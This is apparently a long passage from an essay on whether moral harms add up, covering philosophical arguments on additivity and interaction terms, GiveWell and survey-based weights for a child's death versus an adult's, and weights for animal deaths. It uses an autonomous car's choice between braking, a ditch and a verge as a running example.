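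Warren Quinn's reply suggests a way to keep the sum. He takes the claim about killing to concern how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. Suppose allowing a death counts for 1, causing one counts for 3, and an act is permissible if the number of lives it saves is greater than the total weight of the deaths it allows or causes. Driving past Charlie saves two lives and allows one death, which counts for 1, so it is permissible. Pushing the boulder saves two lives but causes one death, which counts for 3, so it is not. Smith and Jones save nobody, so both act wrongly. A plain sum gives the usual verdict on all four acts. It also gives Smith a worse total than Jones, but on Quinn's view that does not make him more to blame, because blame depends mainly on motive and expected harm.

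Kagan's criticism applies to setting weights through trade-off questions, because these questions are contrast arguments with numbers. The analyst varies one or two harms, holds everything else fixed, and then uses the answer in situations where other factors differ. A driver's weight based on questions about blameless drivers may not apply to reckless ones.

### Brown on double counting

Kagan treats additivity as a substantial and doubtful assumption. In *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020), Brown replies that additivity, correctly defined, rules out almost nothing.

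Brown starts with an inadequate definition, which he calls naive additivity. It requires the value of two facts together to equal the sum of their separate values:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

On a view inspired by Immanuel Kant, it is better if a virtuous person is happy, but also better if a vicious person is unhappy. This conflicts with the idea that values simply add, which would require happiness to make the same difference in both cases.

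Brown answers that naive additivity, which sets v(X and Y) equal to v(X) + v(Y), is absurd anyway. "X and X" is the same fact as X, so the formula gives v(X) = 2v(X), which is true only if v(X) is zero. Since X could be anything, nothing would have any value. The cause is double counting, as in listing both "all deaths" and "deaths of children". "Virtuous" and "happy" overlap because each implies "virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts the shared part twice.

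Brown's corrected definition removes the overlap:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

The last term covers only what has to be added to X to get "X and Y". With this definition, Brown proves that someone can start with any values for complete outcomes and find values for their parts that add up to them. The smallest parts are the denials of complete outcomes, such as "not both virtuous and happy". If the values of the n complete outcomes sum to S, the value of each denial is S/(n − 1) minus the value of the outcome it denies.

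Brown gives the four outcomes in the Kantian example values of 6, 4, 2 and 0. These sum to 12, and 12/3 is 4, so the values of the denials are as follows:

| Complete outcome | Value | Value of its denial |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 |

Someone who is virtuous and happy is not in any of the other three states. Not being in those states has values of 0, 2 and 4, which add up to the required 6. The same calculation gives the right value for each of the other outcomes.

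Brown defends only the claim that the values of the parts add up to the total. He derives those values from the totals, which may seem like cheating if the parts are supposed to explain the totals. He accepts that additivity would be a significant claim if the parts had to explain the whole, but he finds that version very implausible. He also argues that the values of the parts have no practical importance here, because a fact like "virtuous or happy" is never true on its own. It is always true as part of some more specific outcome, and that outcome is what people have reason to care about.

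This defence doesn't help a model limited to a few properties. Ten yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways, so Brown's method needs 1,024 values, whereas a weighted sum needs ten weights. A weighted sum is mainly used to score outcomes that nobody has judged yet, and Brown's values can't be used for this because they come from judgements of complete outcomes.

Additivity becomes a constraint once the analysis is limited to a short, fixed list of independent properties. Brown discusses a definition by Graham Oddie that requires such a list, although analysts may choose which one. The Kantian view is not additive if the properties are "virtuous" and "happy", but it is if "happy" is replaced with "gets what they deserve". Virtue then adds 4 and desert adds 2, which gives the 6, 4, 2 and 0 in the table. Other views are not additive with any pair of yes-or-no properties, such as the view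 that being virtuous and happy is better than the other three states, which are all equally good. If the best state has properties X and Y, losing X makes things worse when Y is present but makes no difference when Y is absent, so X cannot have a fixed weight.

Brown thinks Oddie's definition is arbitrarily restrictive. For example, it can't apply when there are exactly five complete outcomes, because five is prime and so can't be the number of combinations of independent properties. That is a reasonable objection to a general theory of value, but an analyst who has drawn up a list of harms has already accepted the restriction. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the harms on that particular list add, and the answer can be different for another list.

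### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that a sum fails even for some very ordinary combinations of two factors. His subject is reasons for and against an act. Each factor has a value of +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, so the absence of a reason for the act counts against it. The values are multiplied by weights and added. With a strict threshold, one ought to do the act only if the total is above zero. With a weak threshold, a total of exactly zero is enough. (By "ought", Keeling means that the act is permitted.)

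Sometimes a person ought to act only if two moral factors are both present. A witness asked to confirm having seen the defendant plotting against the state ought to do so only if it is true and the state is legitimate, since otherwise the answer would be dishonest or unjust. In other cases, either factor is enough on its own. Someone who promised their grandmother to give money to homeless people, and then meets a person in need, has one reason to give because of the promise and another because giving would be kind.

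If both weights are 1, the two thresholds give these results:

| Factors present | Total | Strict threshold | Weak threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the first | 0 | No | Yes |
| Only the second | 0 | No | Yes |
| Neither | −2 | No | No |

The strict threshold fits cases where both factors are needed, and the weak one fits cases where either suffices. No choice of weights makes either threshold fit the other kind of case. For a strict threshold to fit a case where either factor suffices, w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁ would both have to be above zero, which is impossible because they sum to zero. For a weak threshold to fit a case where both factors are needed, both differences would have to be below zero, which is impossible for the same reason.

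Keeling argues that if we used the strict threshold in some cases and the weak one in others, the weights would no longer settle what one ought to do, because they can be identical in both kinds of case. Something else would have to set the threshold. It can't be the fact that both factors are needed, because that is already a fact about what one ought to do, so the explanation would be circular.

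He considers two other ways to choose the threshold. The first is to rank the factors and let the higher-ranked one break ties. But the same two factors can both be necessary in one case and each be sufficient in another. Honesty and justice are both needed in the courtroom, yet either would be a sufficient reason to tell a friend that an examiner had swapped your grades by mistake. The second is to leave ties to judgement. But if the judgement follows a principle, that principle belongs in the theory and judgement is unnecessary, and if it doesn't, the verdict is arbitrary.

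Keeling also rejects three changes to the model:

- A constant, or "bias", could be added to the total. With weights of 1, a bias of −1 fits cases where both factors are needed and +1 fits cases where either suffices. No single bias fits both, so the problem of choosing a threshold returns as a problem of choosing a bias.
- Absent factors could count as 0 instead of −1. A strict threshold then fits cases where either factor suffices. It can't fit cases where both are needed, because two weights that are each zero or less can't have a positive sum.
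- The weights could be ranges instead of exact numbers, such as 0.5 to 1. If the reasons for the act must win on every set of weights within the ranges, the model fits only cases where both factors are needed. If winning on one set is enough, it fits only cases where either suffices.

The dilemma is less of a problem for a weighted sum of harms, which compares options with each other rather than with zero. Suppose a car should swerve if this prevents more harm than it causes, and each of two pedestrians in its lane counts for 1. If swerving would cause 1.5 units of harm, the car should swerve only when both pedestrians are there, but if it would cause 0.5, one pedestrian is enough. The weights and the rule are the same in both cases. The harm from swerving acts as the bias, so it is clear why the bias differs.

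Keeling could reply that his examples assume all other considerations are balanced, but that is hard to believe of some of them. In one, a shopper who still needs baked beans and a purple scarf ought to enter a shop that sells either. Going in takes a little time, and presumably the shopper should enter because each item is worth more than that time. The examples about honesty and justice are harder to explain in this way. His argument also remains a problem for any rule with a fixed limit, such as a ban on manoeuvres with a harm score above a certain level, whatever the alternatives.

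### Listing finer properties

The least drastic fix is to keep adding up values but revise the list of what counts. Schwarz likes riding his bike and likes listening to music, but not both at once. He concludes that his list should also include being able to focus, rather than that the values fail to add. In his view, if the same change sometimes makes things better and sometimes worse, the list is missing a property.

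Keeling accepts that this can explain some apparent counterexamples. In one, a bomb explodes only if two switches are in opposite positions, and two villains each plan to flip one. People ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, and no pair of weights on the two villains gives that result. But the reason to panic is the explosion, so the list needs only one entry, "the bomb goes off".

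For the car, an analyst can replace "driver's death" with two harms, "death of a driver who caused the danger", weighted 0.5, and "death of a driver who did not", weighted 1. When the driver is at fault, the totals are then 0.030 for the ditch and 0.053 for the verge, as they should be.

This approach makes the list of properties longer. If fault matters for pedestrians too, and so does whether they were crossing legally, each kind of victim needs four entries. In the extreme case, every complete outcome becomes its own property. Schwarz accepts this as a last resort, and he regards additivity as a rule for thinking systematically about value rather than a claim that a counterexample could refute. But an analyst checking whether a particular list is adequate needs a claim that could turn out to be false.

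Splitting a property into finer ones also makes separability harder to test. A driver can't be both at fault and blameless, so these two properties never occur together in a crash with one driver. Keeling notes that when some properties can't be combined, a ranking may count as separable only because the combinations that would have tested it don't exist.

A commenter on Schwarz's post points out that the sum also depends on a technical assumption that can fail. If two outcomes differ in one property, it must be possible to produce any value between theirs by adjusting that property. Suppose the happiness of deserving people always matters more than the happiness of undeserving people. The possible values then form two separate groups, and no adjustment can produce a value in the gap between them. Schwarz agrees that the assumption might fail but suspects that this isn't a serious problem.

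### Adding interaction terms

Another repair is to add a term for each combination of properties that matters. Let c, d and g be the chances that the child, the driver and the dog die, and let f be 1 if the driver caused the danger and 0 otherwise. The harm is then

1.5c + d + 0.02g − 0.5fd

The last part is an interaction term. It is zero when the driver is blameless, and halves the weight of the driver's death when the driver is at fault. The weights for the child and the dog stay the same. The rules that Agrawal and colleagues added to their model of the Moral Machine work similarly.

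Interaction terms can also produce both of Keeling's patterns with a single threshold. Suppose each factor has a weight of 1 and the analyst adds their product, x₁x₂, as a third term. If the product has a weight of +1, the total is 3 when both factors are present and −1 otherwise, so both are needed. If it has a weight of −1, the total is −3 when neither is present and 1 otherwise, so either suffices. But the score is no longer a plain sum, and the analyst still has to explain why the factors reinforce each other in one case and not in the other.

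Adding interactions quickly increases how many numbers the score needs. Ten properties form 45 pairs, and each pair might need its own term. Including combinations of every size brings the total back to 1,024 numbers, as many as Brown's method needs. Asking people how far fault reduces the importance of a death is also much harder than asking how bad the death is. Analysts therefore need a reason to include each interaction, such as different answers to the same trade-off question.

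### Weights that depend on context

Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, keeps addition but lets the weights change with the circumstances. A reason has a default weight, apart from any particular context, and an embedded weight in the situation at hand. A "disabler" removes the weight altogether, as coercion may do to a promise. An "amplifier" increases it and an "attenuator" reduces it. Tucker adds only the embedded weights. On this account, the driver's fault is an attenuator that reduces the weight of the driver's death from 1 to 0.5.

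Tucker's main example involves two people, Bert and Ernie, who could each receive a benefit. Benefiting either one alone has a weight of 10, but benefiting both has a weight of only 18. Tucker's explanation is that each benefit attenuates the other, reducing its weight from 10 to 9 when they occur together.

The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that this method makes additivity impossible to refute, because someone can always choose default weights and modifiers that fit the case. Tucker replies that nobody should choose them one case at a time. If something modifies a weight in one situation, it should do so in a wide range of others, and an implausible modifier will lead to implausible verdicts elsewhere. He compares the method to how scientists infer the behaviour of electrons, which they can't observe directly.

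Tucker argues that the choice of modifiers is not arbitrary, using the example of a man who can save either his wife or two strangers. If the marriage were a separate reason, the man would have two aims, saving his wife and saving his marriage. That seems a very awkward way to describe his motives. It is more natural to say that the marriage makes her life matter more to him.

Tucker's reply works better for marriage than for Bert and Ernie. Weights of 10 and 8 also add up to 18, so the total alone doesn't establish that each benefit has a weight of 9. To predict the weight of benefiting three people, Tucker would need a rule for how benefits diminish, and the prediction would come entirely from that rule. An analyst could get the same result by treating "people benefited" as one property with a curved score, 10 for one person and 18 for two.

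In the car case, using a context-sensitive weight is the same calculation as adding an interaction term, because multiplying d by a weight of 1 − 0.5f gives d − 0.5fd. Tucker's version may better describe how people think about fault, but it requires just as many judgements.

### The multiplicative form

Keeney and Raiffa offer a more economical way to let harms interact:

1 + kU = ∏(1 + k kᵢuᵢ) = (1 + k k₁u₁)(1 + k k₂u₂)…(1 + k kₙuₙ)

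The scores uᵢ and the total harm U run from 0 at best to 1 at worst. The weight kᵢ is the total harm when property i is at its worst level and all the others are at their best. The constant k describes how the harms combine, and it follows from the weights because U must equal 1 when every property is at its worst. If the weights sum to 1, k is zero and the formula becomes a weighted sum. If they sum to less than 1, k is positive and the total harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms. If they sum to more than 1, k is negative and each harm adds less when the others are present.

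With two properties, the formula is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k k₁k₂u₁u₂

Suppose a parent and child are in danger, and either death alone scores 0.4. Both deaths together must score 1, which is 0.2 more than the sum of the separate scores, so k is 0.2 ÷ (0.4 × 0.4) = 1.25. The extra 0.2 might represent the loss to a family that has nobody left.

The form is correct only if the properties are mutually utility independent, meaning that people's preferences between gambles on any group of properties don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. A plain sum requires the stronger condition that preferences depend only on each property's own probabilities, not on how the harms occur together. Suppose that in one coin toss, both the parent and the child die on heads and neither dies on tails, while in another, the parent dies on heads and the child dies on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of dying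 in either gamble, so a plain sum scores the gambles equally. The formula with k = 1.25 gives 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Someone who prefers the second should not use a plain sum, at least with these two properties alone.

The multiplicative form needs only one more independent number than a plain sum, but this limits what it can represent. A single constant, k, governs every interaction, so the harms must all reinforce one another or all weaken one another. The form also can't represent the Kantian view about happiness and virtue, because under it changing one property never reverses the effect of another.

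The multiplicative formula also can't account for the driver's fault. If fault does no harm unless somebody dies, its weight is zero and it drops out. If it has some weight, it multiplies the combined effect of the other harms by the same amount under every option. That can't change which option is best, because utility independence requires the ranking of risks to the child, the driver and the dog to be the same whether or not the driver is at fault. Someone who thinks the car should go into the ditch because the driver is at fault rejects that condition, and needs an interaction term through which fault changes the weight of the driver's death but not the child's.

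## How much weight a child's death should get

The car example gave a child's death 1.5 times the weight of a driver's, with no reason for that figure. Organisations that divide money between saving children and helping adults have to choose such a weight, and a few publish theirs.

GiveWell, an American nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, is unusually open about how much weight it gives a child's death. GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in its 2025 year. The funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures have since raised their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026).

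### GiveWell's weights

GiveWell's unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell (2025) publishes these weights, last updated in July 2025:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
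| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

The weight of a death peaks between the ages of five and nine, then falls to 12 for people over 80.

GiveWell asks readers to imagine three programmes that cost the same. One doubles the income of six very poor households for a year, another corrects clubfoot in five children, and the third prevents one child's death from malaria. If each household has four people and the child is five, the scores are 24, 150 and 134. Treating clubfoot comes out ahead of saving the child's life, which many people would not have guessed from looking at the table. (GiveWell's full models add other benefits, such as the higher income that healthier children earn later.)

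GiveWell calculates that doubling the weight on consumption would double the estimated value of programmes that raise incomes, but would add only about 20% to the value of programmes that prevent deaths. An income-raising programme that now looks six times as good as giving people cash would then tie with a life-saving programme that now looks ten times as good.

### Disability-adjusted life years

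To compare clubfoot with death, GiveWell starts from a standard measure in public health, the disability-adjusted life year or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (disability weight × years lived with the condition)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. For clubfoot in both feet, GiveWell uses 0.237, the weight of a condition it considers comparable. Suppose a programme corrects 100 cases and the benefit lasts 50 years. It then prevents the equivalent of 100 × 0.237 × 50 = 1,185 years of full disability. GiveWell gives each of those years a weight of 2.3, so the total is

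100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3 ≈ 2,725

Preventing 100 malaria deaths at an average age of one would score 12,700, because GiveWell's weight for that age is 127.

GiveWell derived the figure of 2.3 from its weights for deaths. It divided the value of preventing a death at each age by the average years of life remaining, then averaged the results for ages ten and over. It left out younger children because their deaths have low weights relative to the years of life lost. As a result, preventing a disability from birth can, oddly, score higher than preventing the newborn's death. GiveWell (2020) mentions that blindness had a disability weight of 0.6 in 2008. At that weight, preventing 65 years of blindness from birth would score 0.6 × 65 × 2.3 ≈ 90, compared with 84 for preventing the death.

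GiveWell doesn't rely on DALYs alone because they leave out income, grief and stillbirths. A newborn's death also counts as the worst in DALYs because a newborn has the most years to lose, but many people would rather save an older child.

DALYs used to include age weights as well. The Global Burden of Disease study, which developed the measure in the 1990s, multiplied each year of life by

w(x) = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

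where x is the person's age in that year. A year counts for almost nothing just after birth, about 1.5 at age 25 and about 0.5 at age 80. The reasoning was that other people depend on young adults. Critics replied that a year of healthy life should count the same whoever has it, and the study's 2010 edition dropped the age weights.

These age weights made a child's death count for more relative to an adult's, because a child who dies loses the heavily weighted years of early adulthood, which a forty-year-old has already lived through. If a full life is 80 years, a five-year-old who dies loses 84 weighted years and a forty-year-old loses 37, a ratio of 2.3. Without age weights, they lose 75 and 40 years, a ratio of 1.9. Both comparisons ignore the study's discounting of future years.

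### How GiveWell's numbers changed

GiveWell has revised its weights enough to reverse the order of children and adults:

| Period | Child's death | Adult's death | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 48 | 85 | 0.56 |
| From November 2019 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Since 2020 | 134 (age five) | 86 (age forty) | 1.56 |

GiveWell's early 2019 weights came from its staff, some of whom considered life expectancy, grief, economic contributions and how a child gradually develops into a person. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people their grants affected, and the weights could change when employees joined or left.

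GiveWell therefore paid for a survey of poor households in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents valued young children above adults, the opposite of what staff had thought. GiveWell then gave everyone's death the same weight of 100. Its *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes this as a default that many people would find reasonable, with round numbers used to signal imprecision. The change made little difference to how GiveWell planned to divide money among its recommended charities that year.

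In 2020 GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on which ages they would rather save. It then blended three curves of weight by age: the donors' answers (60%), years of life lost (30%) and the weights of one staff member whose views were near the median (10%). It scaled the result so that the weights for a malaria death under five and one at five or over still averaged 100.

GiveWell gave the donors' answers the most weight mainly because it found their curve the most plausible. That makes the survey weaker as independent evidence, since GiveWell chose it partly for matching what it already believed. The donors also knew little about the lives in question and, as GiveWell says, were not a diverse group. GiveWell calls its current approach unsatisfactory and plans to revisit it. The weight of a child's death relative to an adult's nearly tripled in under two years, mainly because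 GiveWell changed whom it asked.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

For its 2019 survey, the research organisation IDinsight put these questions to people in four regions who were much like those GiveWell's grants are meant to help. The sample included 1,820 people, whose average consumption was $329 a year (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*).

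One set of questions was used to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Surveyors described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and a vaccine or medicine that would cut this to 15 in 1,000, then asked what respondents would pay, in instalments, to protect themselves or their child. The average was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for someone older. Dividing by the risk reduction of 0.005 gives roughly $41,000 and $34,000, so a young child's death counted for 1.2 times as much as an older person's.

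Respondents also chose between programmes for their community. In one question, programme A saved six young children and gave $1,000 each to five families, while programme B saved five children and gave money to more families. The surveyors raised the number of families to see when people would switch to B. About 54% switched at some point, and 8% always chose the cash. The other 38% always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. From these choices, IDinsight estimated values of about $91,000 for a child under five and $48,000 for an older person, a ratio of 1.9.

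Someone who never switches from saving lives to receiving cash has set no upper limit on the value of a life, so the dollar estimate depends heavily on how the statistical model treats such people. In Ghana, where 52% never switched, the central estimate was about $201,000. In Kenya, where 24% never switched, it was about $14,000. The ratio of the value placed on a young child's life to that placed on an older person's varies less. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) puts it between 1.1 and 1.9 across all the methods.

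There are still reasons to doubt the exact ratio. Only 34% of respondents recognized at first that a 1 in 100 risk of death is larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk. In an earlier pilot, making the vaccine thirty times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. Some parents offered less for a child because children's medicine is usually cheaper, which would make the ratio too low. The estimates from choices between ages also implied that the deaths of people over 40 were a benefit, which respondents are unlikely to have meant.

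GiveWell funded new pilots in 2025, partly to find out whether better questions would reduce the number of people who never switched. IDinsight ran the pilots in Kenya and India, where it asked respondents to explain the questions back to the surveyor, gave them time to think, and warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* gave only a 15% chance that a full follow-up survey would change GiveWell's ratio between a young child's death and a year of doubled consumption by more than half.

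IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* found that none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of cash transfers, almost the same share as six years earlier. When the choice was between cash and access to contraception for a young woman, nearly everyone refused the cash.

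IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* treats the match with the 2019 results as support for the original method of asking what people would pay, but the match is better evidence that the refusals to trade are sincere. If the refusals came from confusion, clearer questions should have reduced them. However, a stable refusal to trade doesn't help anyone choose between a ratio of 1.2 and one of 1.9.

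### The value of a statistical life in government

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,200 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $12 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $12 million. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* stresses that this is not the value of any particular person's life. Researchers estimate the figure from surveys like the one in Ghana and Kenya, or from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers require to take a dangerous job.

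Children don't take dangerous jobs, so there is no direct evidence of what they would accept. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult figure for children, $23.2 million instead of $11.6 million. It had already used a doubled figure to assess a safety standard for window blind cords, which can strangle young children. The standard's costs were still greater than its benefits, and the child's figure would have had to be about three times the adult's to change that. The Commission issued the standard anyway, as it was legally free to do, and a federal appeals court later overturned it.

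Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, argue against a premium for children. American workers' job choices imply a value of life that rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62. Extending that curve back to childhood would give children very low values. Studies of what parents do to protect their children, such as using car seats or buying bicycle helmets, don't show a clear premium either.

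Surveys of parents more often find a higher value for children, but the results are mixed. In one analysis of a French survey about pesticides in food, parents valued a reduction in their child's risk at 2.6 times a reduction in their own. They valued a reduction for other adults in the household at 2.5 times their own, so they may have been putting their family first rather than favoring children.

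Kniesner and Viscusi also point out that doubling the value of a child's death creates a sudden drop at age 18. Under the Commission's proposal, the value would fall by 50%, from $24.6 million for a death at 17 to $12.3 million for a death at 18, in 2022 prices. Comparing the Commission's child figure with a wage-based adult figure of $6.1 million gives a fall of 75%, which overstates the problem because the two figures come from different sources. A gradual curve like GiveWell's would remove the sudden drop and keep the premium for children.

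They recommend using one average value of life for all ages in most cases, but counting years of life instead when a policy extends life only briefly, as a drug for terminal illness might. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried varying the value by age in 2003, when it took 37% off the value of the lives of people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution. It dropped the discount after a public outcry.

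The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has moved towards the same position. In 2012 it advised using a figure for children 1.5 to 2 times as high as for adults, but it dropped that advice in its 2025 meta-analysis, which combines studies from around the world. *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives base values of $7.1 million for OECD countries, $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world. It advises against adjusting these values for age or adding a premium for children.

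This advice applies a single value to all ages because there is no agreed adjustment for children, not because the researchers found that children and adults count equally. They excluded estimates for children from their data. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* explains that they reviewed other people's work on the question, including a review in which the value for children was up to 4.66 times the parents' value for themselves, and judged the evidence too limited to set a figure.

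A deeper problem with taking a moral weight from these figures is that what people will pay depends on how much money they have. The OECD advises scaling the value of a statistical life in proportion to a country's income per person, which is why its figure for the United States is about three times its figure for the world. This can make sense if the purpose is to avoid buying people more safety than they would choose at that price. But it doesn't mean that an American's death is three times as bad. The low value at age 18 calls for similar caution, since most 18-year-olds don't have much money.

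### The ratios in the car example

Four of these ratios can go straight into the car example, with the driver's death at 1 and the dog's at 0.02.

| Source of the ratio | Child's weight | A: brake | B: ditch | C: verge | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, early 2019 | 0.56 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.039 | C |
| GiveWell, after the survey | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.048 | C |
| GiveWell, ages five and forty | 1.56 | 0.156 | 0.060 | 0.059 | C |
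| Survey, choices for the community | 1.9 | 0.190 | 0.060 | 0.066 | B |

As before, the ditch becomes the better option once the child's weight is above 1.6, so the verge is only just better under GiveWell's current weights. The survey in Ghana and Kenya supports either option, because one of its main estimates is above 1.6 and the other is 1.2. Braking is never the best option, although it scores slightly better than the ditch under the staff weights of early 2019.

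None of these ratios was meant for cars, and German and EU rules would stop a vehicle from using them.

### Arguments about age

Surveys can narrow the range of ratios, but choosing one within it also requires reasons. Much of the case for giving a child's death more weight is that a child loses more years of life. If a full life is 80 years, a five-year-old loses 75 and a forty-year-old driver loses 40, so the child's death gets about 1.9 times the weight of the driver's and the car should choose the ditch. If the driver is 20, the ratio is only 1.25 and the car should choose the verge. On this view, a fixed ratio of 1.5 can't be right for every driver.

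Counting years of life lost would also change priorities outside road safety. Kniesner and Viscusi note that the average cancer death takes away less than 40% as many years as the average death in a car crash. A government that followed this argument would move money from cancer and air pollution to road safety and childhood disease. Some people would welcome that, but it is a large change to accept because of an intuition about children.

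The fair innings argument is based instead on the years people have already had, and the ratio it gives depends on what counts as a fair share. If a person's claim shrinks steadily until 80, the ratio for two healthy people is 75 to 40, the same as for years lost. If everyone has an equal claim until they reach, say, 70, the child and the driver count equally and the ratio is 1. People who appeal to fair shares rarely say which version they mean, and in the car example the two versions lead to different choices.

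If the weight depends on years lost, or on a claim to life that shrinks steadily from birth, a newborn's death is worse than a five-year-old's. GiveWell's weights imply the reverse, with 84 for the newborn and 134 for the five-year-old. The usual justification is that a newborn's interests have yet to develop. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that how bad a death is for the victim depends both on the future they lose and on how closely their mind connects them to that future. A newborn has almost none of the memories, attachments and plans that a five-year-old has, so on his view the loss matters less for the newborn.

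This view avoids a sudden jump in weight at birth. A strict count of years lost gives no weight to a stillbirth a month before the due date but counts a death just after birth as the loss of a whole lifetime. GiveWell's donors preferred a gradual rise, and its 2020 weight for such a stillbirth was 33. The view can also explain the result about blindness, because someone blind from birth lives with the disability as an older child and an adult, with fully developed interests, while a newborn who dies never reaches that stage.

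The argument for giving a newborn's death less weight, that newborns have few plans and weak links to their own future, also applies to some adults with severe cognitive disabilities. Few people would accept a lower weight for these adults' deaths, and anyone who rejects it for them needs another reason to accept it for newborns. The argument matters a great deal to a charity choosing between newborn care and malaria prevention. It makes little difference on the road, because a child old enough to run in front of a car has most of these links to the future.

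All three conflict with the idea that people have equal worth, so every death should have the same weight. This idea gives a ratio of 1 and needs no curve, which is part of its appeal to regulators. But equal worth doesn't by itself settle how bad each death is. A doctor can treat a child and a pensioner with equal respect and still think the child would lose more by dying. The principle is more convincing as a limit on how institutions may treat people. An agency that values everyone's safety equally doesn't have to tell older citizens that it will spend less to protect them.

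## Weighing harm to animals against harm to people

The ratios for children compare one person's death with another's, but comparing a person's death with a dog's involves two separate questions. The first is how much welfare the dog loses, where welfare means how well a life goes for the one living it. The second is whether a dog's loss of welfare counts as much as an equal loss to a person. A single weight such as 0.02 combines the two answers, so people can agree on it for different reasons.

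### Taking the dog's weight apart

The weight of an animal's death relative to a person's can be written as

w = s × r × (years the animal loses ÷ years the person loses)

Here r is the animal's welfare range (the distance between the best and worst states it can be in) as a fraction of a person's. The factor s is how much a unit of the animal's welfare counts compared with a unit of a person's. If equal welfare counts equally, s is 1.

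Suppose a dog has half a human's welfare range and loses 6 years of life, while a driver loses 40. With s at 1, the weight of the dog's death is

0.5 × 6/40 = 0.075

The deaths of about 13 dogs are then as bad as the death of one driver, compared with 50 dogs at the weight of 0.02 used in the car example. This assumes that the lost years would have been equally good for both, relative to the best each can experience. The higher weight raises the verge's total from 0.058 to 0.108. The ditch's total stays at 0.060, so the car should now choose B.

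Someone who accepts these figures for welfare and years can defend a weight of 0.02 only by holding that a dog's welfare counts for about 27% as much as the same amount of human welfare. Someone else might count equal welfare equally and arrive at 0.02 by putting a dog's welfare range at 0.13. Evidence that dogs can suffer half as intensely as people should raise the second person's weight to 0.075 but leave the first person's unchanged, because the first person already believes dogs can suffer that much.

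Anyone who counts lost years for the dog should also count them for the child. That gives the child a weight of about 1.9, and the ditch is then better unless the dog's weight is below 0.014.

The formula for suffering doesn't include the years. If s is 1 and r is 0.5, an hour of a dog's worst pain is half as bad as an hour of a person's worst pain, even though the dog's death is only a thirteenth as bad as the driver's. A single entry for "harm to animals" therefore can't weight both suffering and death correctly.

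### Whether equal welfare counts equally

The philosopher Peter Singer is the best-known defender of equal consideration of interests. Selter's review of *How to Count Animals, More or Less* summarises the idea as giving like interests the same consideration, whoever has them. This sets s at 1, but it doesn't make a dog's death as bad as a person's, because a person usually has more to lose.

One objection to giving animals and people equal claims is about fairness. Many people think help should go first to those whose lives go worst. A mouse's life contains much less welfare than almost any person's, so if mice had equal claims, they would come before the poorest people. Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that a theory of just distribution is more plausible if people have stronger claims than animals.

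A plain weighted sum avoids that problem because it gives no priority to the worst off. But it still implies that, other effects aside, if a mouse and a person are in equal pain and there is only one dose of painkiller, it makes no difference who gets it. Most people can't believe that, and this is probably the strongest objection to equal consideration.

Kagan's alternative is graded moral status, on which s varies with an individual's mental capacities. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he argues that the features that make someone matter morally come in degrees, and that those who have them to a greater degree should count for more unless there is a special reason not to count them that way. On this view, people count for more than dogs, and some animals count for more than others. Kagan describes his theory as a sketch and doesn't offer a table of values for s. He also doesn't think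 it excuses how people treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

The most serious objection to this view is that, if mental capacities determine status, humans with severe cognitive impairments count for less than other humans. Kagan softens this by giving some extra status to anyone who could have been a person in the full sense, but he accepts that their status would still be lower. The objection also applies to ordinary adults, whose capacities differ slightly. Kagan suggests that these differences may be small enough to ignore in practice. It is harder to argue that they don't count in principle, because that requires explaining why variation matters everywhere except within the normal human range.

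Graded status may also count the same facts twice. If r is set at 0.5 because a dog's mind is simpler, using that fact again to set s at 0.27 needs a separate justification. Kagan's defenders can reply that r measures how much the dog has to lose and s measures the strength of its claim, but they then have to show that a simpler mind weakens the claim as well as reducing the loss.

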